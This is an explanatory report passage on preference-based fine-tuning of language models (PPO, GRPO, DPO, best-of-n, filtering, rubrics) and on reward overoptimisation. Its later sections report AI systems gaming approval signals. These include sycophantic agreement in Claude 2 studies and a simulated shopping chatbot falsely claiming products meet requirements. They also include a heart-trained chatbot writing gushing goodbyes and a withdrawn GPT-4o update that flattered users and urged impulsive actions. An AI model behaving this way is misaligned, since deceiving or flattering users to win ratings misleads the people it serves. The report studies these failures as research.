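| A | 2.0 | 49% | 69% | 99.8% |
| Drift (nats) | | 0.18 | 0.53 | 1.37 |

A strong penalty leaves the probability spread across several answers, while a weak one puts almost all of it on the highest-scoring answer. A real model has too many possible answers to compute this solution directly, so developers approximate it by sampling.

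### PPO and group-relative methods

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard algorithm in early RLHF, including InstructGPT. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each token, which is how much better the result was than expected. It then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected result. The drawbacks of PPO that Jiang and colleagues list include the value model's high memory use and the algorithm's sensitivity to its settings.

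To keep each update small, PPO limits how much it can gain from changing any one token. For a token with advantage $a$, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\, a,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, a\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{the token's probability now}}{\text{its probability when sampled}}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token has a positive advantage, the expression stops growing once the token's probability has risen by 20%. Raising the probability further brings no gain until the algorithm samples new answers. Clipping limits the policy's distance from a recent version of itself, not from the fixed reference model as the KL penalty does.

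Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value model. According to *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the method comes from the DeepSeekMath project. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expectation:

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of its scores.

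The four painkiller scores average 1.125, so the advantages before scaling are −0.925 for C, −0.225 for B, 0.275 for D and 0.875 for A. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.661, gives −1.40, −0.34, 0.42 and 1.32. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update makes the wording of A and D more likely and that of C and B less likely. B's wording becomes less likely even though B is correct and scores well above zero, because the update depends only on how its score compares with the rest of the group.

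Lambert notes that developers often sample many more answers per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because the signal comes entirely from comparing answers within the group. He also describes a bias from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives very easy and very hard questions larger advantages than questions of medium difficulty. For example, suppose a model gives 16 answers to a maths problem, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. If eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.9.

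The original formula averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 30-word answer has about ten times the weight of a token in a 300-word answer. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, instead averages over all tokens in the group at once. It describes this version as widely used and fairer for long chains of reasoning.

GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the training loss rather than the reward, but some developers leave it out. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a theoretical study of training on checkable rewards, reports that many implementations set $\beta$ to zero. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty when training a model to solve maths problems with tools. The omission is probably less risky there because the reward comes from a rule-based verifier. A reward model that has learned to favour confident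 answers could give a wrong answer a high score for its confident wording, which a verifier that checks the result would not do.

### DPO: the same problem without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same penalised problem and avoids both the reward model and the sampling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced it, turns the exact solution around. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

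$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Replacing the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, leaves a loss that a developer can compute from recorded comparisons alone:

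$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the loss of a reward model, with the policy itself serving as the reward model. The score for an answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed.

Suppose the painkiller data contain the pair "A chosen, C rejected". At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making A more probable relative to C. The scores of 2.0 for A and 0.2 for C imply that judges would prefer A in 86% of comparisons. If 86% of the recorded labels favoured A and $\beta$ were 1, the loss would be lowest when the probability of A relative to C had risen by a factor of 6, which is the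 ratio of 49% to 8% in the table above. In this idealised case, DPO and reward-based fine-tuning arrive at the same policy.

This report places DPO beside the reward-based methods because they share that solution. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that $\beta$ trades expected reward against divergence from the starting model in both. In practice, the methods can differ a good deal. If every recorded judge chose A over C, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their log-probabilities widens, and the formula doesn't limit how far the model drifts. Because the loss depends only on this gap, A can become less probable as long as C loses probability faster. Standard DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, which another model may have written, while PPO and GRPO keep using new judgements of the current policy's answers.

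### Selection: sampling several answers and keeping the best

Best-of-n sampling needs no training. The developer samples $n$ answers from the reference model and shows the user the one with the highest score:

$$y = y_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{k \le n}\, r(x, y_k).$$

With the four painkiller answers, best-of-4 returns A. The model's parameters stay the same, but the user is in effect talking to a different policy that favours high-scoring answers. This policy's divergence from the reference model is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$ and about 1.84 nats for $n = 16$. Researchers had long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

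A counterexample to the formula is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Taking more samples can raise the probability of the better answer from 50% to at most 100%, a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when $n$ is small enough that the model hardly ever writes the same answer twice, which is often true for a long essay but rarely for a yes-or-no question. In either case the bound grows slowly. Going from 16 samples to 1,000, more than 60 times as many, raises it from 1.84 to 5.9 nats.

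Selection can come very close to the solution of the penalised problem. If the reference model gave each of the four painkiller answers a probability of 25%, and a developer drew four samples with repeats allowed, the developer would select A 68% of the time, with a drift of 0.59 nats. The exact solution for $\beta = 0.5$ gives A a probability of 69%, with a drift of 0.53 nats.

The obvious disadvantage is that every reply costs $n$ times as much to generate. Rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning moves this cost into training. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one, and trains the model on it as if a person had written it:

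$$\max_\theta \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(y^j \mid x^j),$$

where the sum runs over the selected answers. Jiang and colleagues describe RAFT, a method that repeats this cycle, and a similar stage that Meta used before PPO when training its Llama 2 chat model. For the painkiller question, the only training example would be A. The other three have no influence, whereas GRPO would also have pushed the model away from C. Jiang and colleagues make the general point that imitating preferred answers may not stop a model from producing the kind people dislike.

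### Filtering and tagging existing text

Filtering applies the same formula to text from elsewhere, such as old conversations, web pages or another model's output. The developer scores each item, drops those below a threshold and trains on the rest. In one project that Jiang and colleagues review, a language model wrote instructions to fit existing web text, rated the resulting pairs and was trained on the better ones. Developers can also filter pretraining text, for example to remove dangerous material.

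If the four painkiller answers were already in a dataset, a filter with a threshold of 1.0 would keep D and A and drop C and B. D and A would then count equally, because a plain filter ignores how far an item is above the threshold. B, the short and correct answer, misses the threshold by 0.1. But the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, so the reward model could just as well have scored every painkiller answer 0.5 higher, and the filter would then keep B. The same shift would not affect GRPO, best-of-n or the exact solution. A threshold that applies to many prompts therefore needs scores that are comparable between prompts. Ratings on a fixed scale, or a separate cut-off for each prompt, would avoid the problem.

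A developer who does not want to throw text away can label it instead. Conditional training puts a tag $c$ in front of each example according to its quality and teaches the model to predict the text given the tag:

$$\max_\theta \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(y^j \mid x^j, c^j).$$

When the model answers users, the developer always supplies the "good" tag. C and B would stay in the painkiller data with a "poor" tag, so the model could learn from them what a poor answer looks like. Jiang and colleagues report several kinds of tag, including speaker labels that vary with data quality, written criticism and the score as text. If the tags are scores, the developer asks for the maximum score when the model answers users. NVIDIA's researchers similarly steered a model with the HelpSteer ratings.

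Jiang and colleagues' four families of training losses don't line up neatly with the three uses:

| Use | Method | Family in Jiang and colleagues | Result for the four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | PPO and GRPO | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | GRPO makes A and D more likely, B and C less |
| Reward, by the same derivation | DPO | Contrastive learning | A gains on C |
| Selection | Best-of-4 when answering | None, since no training takes place | The user sees A |
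| Selection | Rejection sampling, then fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on preferred outputs | The model trains on A |
| Filtering | Threshold of 1.0 | Fine-tuning on preferred outputs | The model trains on A and D |
| Filtering | Tagging | Preference-conditioned fine-tuning | The model trains on all four, with A and D tagged "good" |

Rejection sampling and threshold filtering belong to the same family because they use the same training loss. But rejection sampling trains the model on its own answers, which it could already produce, while threshold filtering can keep text from other sources that is unlike anything the model would produce.

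### When the top-scoring answer is false

A says that a dangerous drug combination is safe, and it has the highest score. What happens next depends on the use.

Under GRPO, A has the largest advantage, so the update raises the probability of its wording more than that of any other answer. The error also lowers the advantages of the correct answers. If a pharmacist had caught it and given A a score of 0, the group average would have been 0.625 and B's advantage 0.275 instead of −0.225. The wrong score therefore makes the algorithm push the model away from B, the short, correct answer. The next round of sampling starts from a policy more likely to write answers like A, and if the reward model scores those highly too, the error compounds.

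DPO makes A more probable relative to C, but it can't repeat the mistake in later rounds unless the developer collects new pairs. The damage also depends on which pair was recorded, since "D chosen, C rejected" would have taught the model nothing false, even with the same faulty judge.

In best-of-4, one user gets a dangerous answer, but the model hasn't learned anything, and the developer can replace the reward model the same afternoon. If the developer fine-tunes on the selected answer, the model learns the falsehood, with no correct answer to offset it. The threshold filter raises A's share of the painkiller answers from a quarter to a half, though A was already in the data. Tagging is a little worse in one way, because it marks A as an example of "good" and the developer then asks for "good" in every conversation.

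Selecting from more samples makes such an error more frequent. Suppose that 10% of the model's answers to medical questions are confident falsehoods and that the reward model always scores these above correct answers. Best-of-4 then returns a falsehood whenever at least one of the four samples is false, which happens 34% of the time, and best-of-16 does so 81% of the time. The average reward model score would still rise as the number of samples increased.

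### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means raising a measured score so far that the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

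The gold score first rose and then fell, even though the policy was still optimising the proxy score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

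Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one.

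The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Its effect was much like stopping the run early, and the researchers set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warned that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, some of the optimisation would select for lucky noise, but the gold score would still rise, only more slowly than the proxy score. A decline suggests that errors get worse or more common among the highest-scoring answers, as with confident medical falsehoods.

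The gold model was an imperfect imitation of people, and the models are now old, but later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and related methods also overoptimise, although they have no separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. A quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the fact that it turns down.

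Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much drift a given amount of preference data can justify. In their theoretical model, answers have normally distributed true scores with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a drift of at most $K$ nats, no method can improve the average answer by more than

$$s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

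where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this ceiling, and it risks overoptimisation. The amount of drift that the data support therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters acted as the judge, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons ($M$). The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the case for the square root rests mainly on the theory and the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers. They left human labels and policy training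 to future work, though these conditions matter most to a developer deciding when to stop.

### What each use demands of the signal

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it scores the better answer higher on a test set. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the most accurate reward model is the best choice for every use. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, safety and maths. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four.

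For best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy predicted the results well. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to every prompt in seven standard tests, the correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), also found that reward models with higher scores made better selections in code and maths.

The link was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against each of 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table shows results for five of the 17 reward models. Its last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

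| Reward model's base | Its training data | Benchmark score | After PPO | With best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork preferences | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork preferences | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork preferences only | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu preferences | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu preferences with labels reversed | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |

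The most accurate of the 17 reward models was the best at best-of-n selection but almost useless for PPO, where a reward model that scored 23 points lower produced a far better policy. Very bad reward models did harm, but among those that started from the same model as the policy and were trained on the same prompts, any benchmark score from about 50 to 69 led to roughly the same PPO result. Performance dropped when either the starting model or the prompts differed. Malik and colleagues found that scores on other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n performance well and PPO performance badly.

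The results don't establish why origins matter, but they narrow down the explanation. The Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the starting model's own answers. Best-of-16 stays within 1.84 nats of the starting model, while PPO can go further, so the reward models most likely failed on answers that the policy learned to write during training. The experiment covers only one starting model and 17 reward models, and the reported results are for the best checkpoint from each set of runs. Picking the best checkpoint amounts to stopping training at the right moment, so it would hide much of any overoptimisation.

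Reward-based fine-tuning therefore needs a signal that is accurate on the policy's own new answers, including kinds of answer that didn't exist when the judges labelled the data. It also needs scores that differ enough to learn from. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that training depends on the spread of scores across a policy's answers as well as on the scores' accuracy. A reward model that gave the painkiller answers 1.10, 1.11, 1.12 and 1.13 would rank them as before, so best-of-4 would make the same choice, but the differences would be too small for PPO to learn much from.

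Selection requires the reward model to be accurate at the top of the ranking. If the reward model swapped the scores of B and C, best-of-4 would still return A, but GRPO would push hardest against the wrong one of the two. A reward model that confuses the two best candidates can fail at selection even if it orders the poor ones correctly.

Filtering needs a signal that is accurate on existing text and consistent across prompts. The RewardBench 2 experiments did not measure this, and a reward model that learned from chatbot answers may well misjudge web pages. But unlike the answers a policy will write during training, the text to be filtered already exists, so the developer can read a sample of what the filter kept and dropped before training begins.

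## Helpfulness: what users and labellers approve of

Helpfulness is how well an answer does what the user needs done. Developers can't read this off an answer, so they record something easier, such as a labeller's choice, a thumbs up or a return visit the next day. These records measure approval (how a person reacts on reading the answer) or engagement (how much people use the product). Long-term benefit, which is how much better off the user is weeks or years later, hardly ever gets into the data. All four usually rise together, because people like a tool that works and come back to it. But any two of them can come apart:

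| Pair | A case where they come apart |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness and approval | A freelancer asks whether dog food is tax-deductible. The correct answer is no, and it gets a thumbs down. |
| Helpfulness and engagement | A reply that repairs a spreadsheet at the first attempt ends the conversation. A reply that repairs one formula at a time prolongs it. |
| Helpfulness and long-term benefit | A student needs an essay by the morning, gets a good one and learns nothing about writing. |
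| Approval and engagement | A user loves a recipe, cooks it and doesn't open the app again for a month. |
| Approval and long-term benefit | An angry employee is delighted with a resignation letter and regrets sending it. |
| Engagement and long-term benefit | A lonely user talks to a chatbot every evening and stops ringing friends. |

Whether writing an essay for a student is helpful depends on what counts as the student's need. If the student needed to learn to write, the essay didn't help. Developers mostly avoid this question by judging helpfulness by the user's intention. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers that a helpful output follows the user's intention, which includes "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". They also noted that a business that builds on a model may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform,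 which can conflict with what users want.

### Why comparisons suit this goal

Most requests have no single right answer. Labellers classed 57% of InstructGPT's prompts as open-ended generation or brainstorming and about 18% as classification or question answering. One sample prompt is a request for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. No reference text exists for that story and no program can check it, but almost anyone can say which of two versions is better.

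The user can also often judge the answer, and may know things that nobody else does. Someone who wants a cover letter knows whether the draft sounds like them, and someone who wants a dinner suggestion knows what is in the fridge. A paid labeller sees only the prompt and has to guess what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this guess may be wrong. A general pool of contractors includes neither the user, who is the best judge of the cover letter, nor a pharmacist, who is the best judge of the painkiller question.

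### InstructGPT

InstructGPT established the usual three training stages: fine-tuning on demonstrations, training a reward model and optimising against it with PPO. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had only been pretrained. Labellers wrote most of the demonstration prompts themselves, whereas most of the 33,207 prompts for the reward model came from OpenAI's customers. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, so these prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt at once. The PPO stage used 31,144 unlabelled customer prompts.

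PPO made the model worse at some standard language tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. To reduce it, they added a term to the penalised reward that PPO maximises:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big].$$

The pretraining term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding this term worked better than strengthening the KL penalty, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on a few tests.

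Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Fine-tuning the large model with PPO took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly because public datasets are weighted towards tasks that are easy to score automatically, which few customers were asking for.

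These win rates measure approval by people OpenAI hired and instructed. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model wasn't just fitting the tastes of those who had. But both groups came from the same vendors, and the customers who wrote the prompts didn't rate the outputs.

The instructions given to labellers probably made InstructGPT hedge on some easy questions. When the model was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there is no way to predict the result accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. If so, the labellers made the model less helpful on easy questions by following their instructions.

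### Specialist labellers

Human comparison data have since become more specialised. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. About 46% cover general requests, and the rest cover code, science and 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions, software work experience for the code and fluency for the other languages. They could search the web but not use a language model.

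At least three annotators compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This filtering partly explains the very high agreement in the published data (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect). The researchers also removed unsafe prompts and answers, so the dataset is about as close to pure helpfulness data as any large dataset.

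They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct against three reward models, using a method related to GRPO that scores each answer against the average of the others. The table's RM-Bench column measures the reward model's accuracy, and the other columns measure the trained model's answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
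| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9 | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4 | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Earlier NVIDIA reward model | 70.7 | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

All three reward models improved the language model, but the most accurate one improved it least. RewardBench 2 showed a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness for PPO. Style may also be a factor, since length affects the English reward model's scores much more than the multilingual one's, and MT Bench uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge.

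The code data show how much helpfulness depends on what annotators look for. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems, where random guessing would score 50%. JudgeBench scores are based only on whether the code is correct, whereas the annotators also had to consider comments and coding style. Both standards are reasonable for a programmer's assistant, but a reward model that learns one can do badly on the other.

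### Signals from live users

A developer with millions of users can learn from them directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the hearts that people can give to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, increased the share of examples with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict the probability that a reply would get one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

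Hearts were chosen over thumbs up because they had the strongest positive link to retention, defined as a new user still being active in the second week. When the share of replies with hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is a correlation, and cheerful people may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back. Retention also measures engagement, so the link doesn't show that the replies helped anyone.

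Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with separate rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a hearts weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. If the starting rate was one in 1,000, a 28% increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. In offline tests, helpfulness and safety scores both fell, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the model maintained both.

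Users often send a heart to end a conversation warmly. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model learned to write warm goodbyes itself and repeated lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The heart predictor also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate.

A user's next message can be more informative than a heart reaction. For example, "No, I meant last year's figures" shows what was wrong with the answer and part of how to correct it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes two ways to use such messages. In the first, a model rewrites the answer to address the user's complaint, producing a pair of better and worse answers. In the second, a reward model ranks new answers using a profile drawn from the user's past conversations.

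Evidence on how well learning from user interactions works is mixed. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that training on 14,000 interactions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, improved performance on all four benchmarks it reports, including instruction following and general knowledge. But *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions written for a test but not on longer, more complex ones. The training methods differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. None of these benchmarks would show whether a model had learned to please people.

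### Rubrics

A rubric replaces "which is better?" with a list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own list of 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria and let a language model do the grading. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when answer $y$ meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

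The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. If there is only one criterion and a program can check it, the formula gives the same reward as a verifier.

Suppose a rubric for the painkiller question has four criteria: the answer warns that the combination is dangerous (essential), names a safer painkiller (important), gets to the point in the first line (optional) and avoids false reassurance (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. If D names a safer painkiller and B doesn't, D scores 0.90 and B scores 0.76. The refusal, C, scores 0.31 for avoiding false reassurance. A scores 0.10 because it gets to the point in the first line, although what it says is false. The earlier reward model scored A highest, but A now comes last because the rubric's writer knew that the combination was dangerous.

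Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. In their most successful version, the grader used the whole rubric to give one mark out of ten instead of applying the formula. Training with this grader beat training with a grader that had no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics for individual prompts.

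A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts helps to separate the sources of the gain:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric clearly beats grading against a reference answer, but the scores are nearly equal, at 32.0% and 31.7%. A rubric or a reference answer alone adds about eight points, and the two together add twelve. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the grader what a good answer contains, whether through a rubric or in another way. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained with them, though the gain on the multiple-choice questions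 suggests that this doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Later work combines rubrics with other signals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one project that used verifiers for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that happened to reach the right answer.

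### Why approval is an unsafe proxy

All these methods except the rubrics reward approval in some form, and a common worry is that this makes models please people at the expense of helping them. The argument has four premises:

1. Training raises whatever the signal records, and the signal records approval.
2. People approve or disapprove according to what they believe when they read an answer.
3. Some features of an answer, such as agreeing with the user, win approval without making the answer more helpful.
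4. Training can find these features and make them more common.

If all four premises hold, enough training on approval can make answers more popular but less helpful. It is hard to dispute that training raises what the signal records, since the training losses contain only that signal and terms such as the KL penalty. It is almost self-evident that people judge by their current beliefs, and doing so causes little harm where those beliefs are accurate, as with the cover letter.

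Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provide the best-known evidence that people approve of answers that agree with them. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were. A regression on these features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful answers.

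The evidence that training then amplifies sycophancy is less clear. Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, and measured several kinds of sycophancy. When they picked the best of up to 32 samples, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, it became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages had contributed. Reinforcement learning did not remove this sycophancy, which suggests that the preference model did not penalise it strongly.

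*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five families of open models for the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects. Base models, which had only been pretrained, largely lacked this tendency, while every checkpoint with later training had it. This suggests that later training contributes to the behaviour, but that training includes supervised fine-tuning, so preference signals may not be the only cause.

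*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the argument's conclusion most directly, though mainly with simulated users. In its main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products. The shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the table of features. Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800 scores 0.8.

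Researchers trained a chatbot with PPO on ratings that a simulated shopper gave immediately after the conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of the purchases fell below zero, so on average the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did. A false claim like this earns a good rating because the shopper rates the chatbot before seeing the product. The setting makes deception unusually easy because the shopper can't check anything, but asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject can be rather similar.

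### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had some 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

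The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

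It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed to the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and also mentions changes to how ChatGPT uses memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Neither account reports results from a model trained without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious test.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training signal. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The user trial compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so it also measured approval and engagement, and a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It released the update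 on the strength of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

### Remedies

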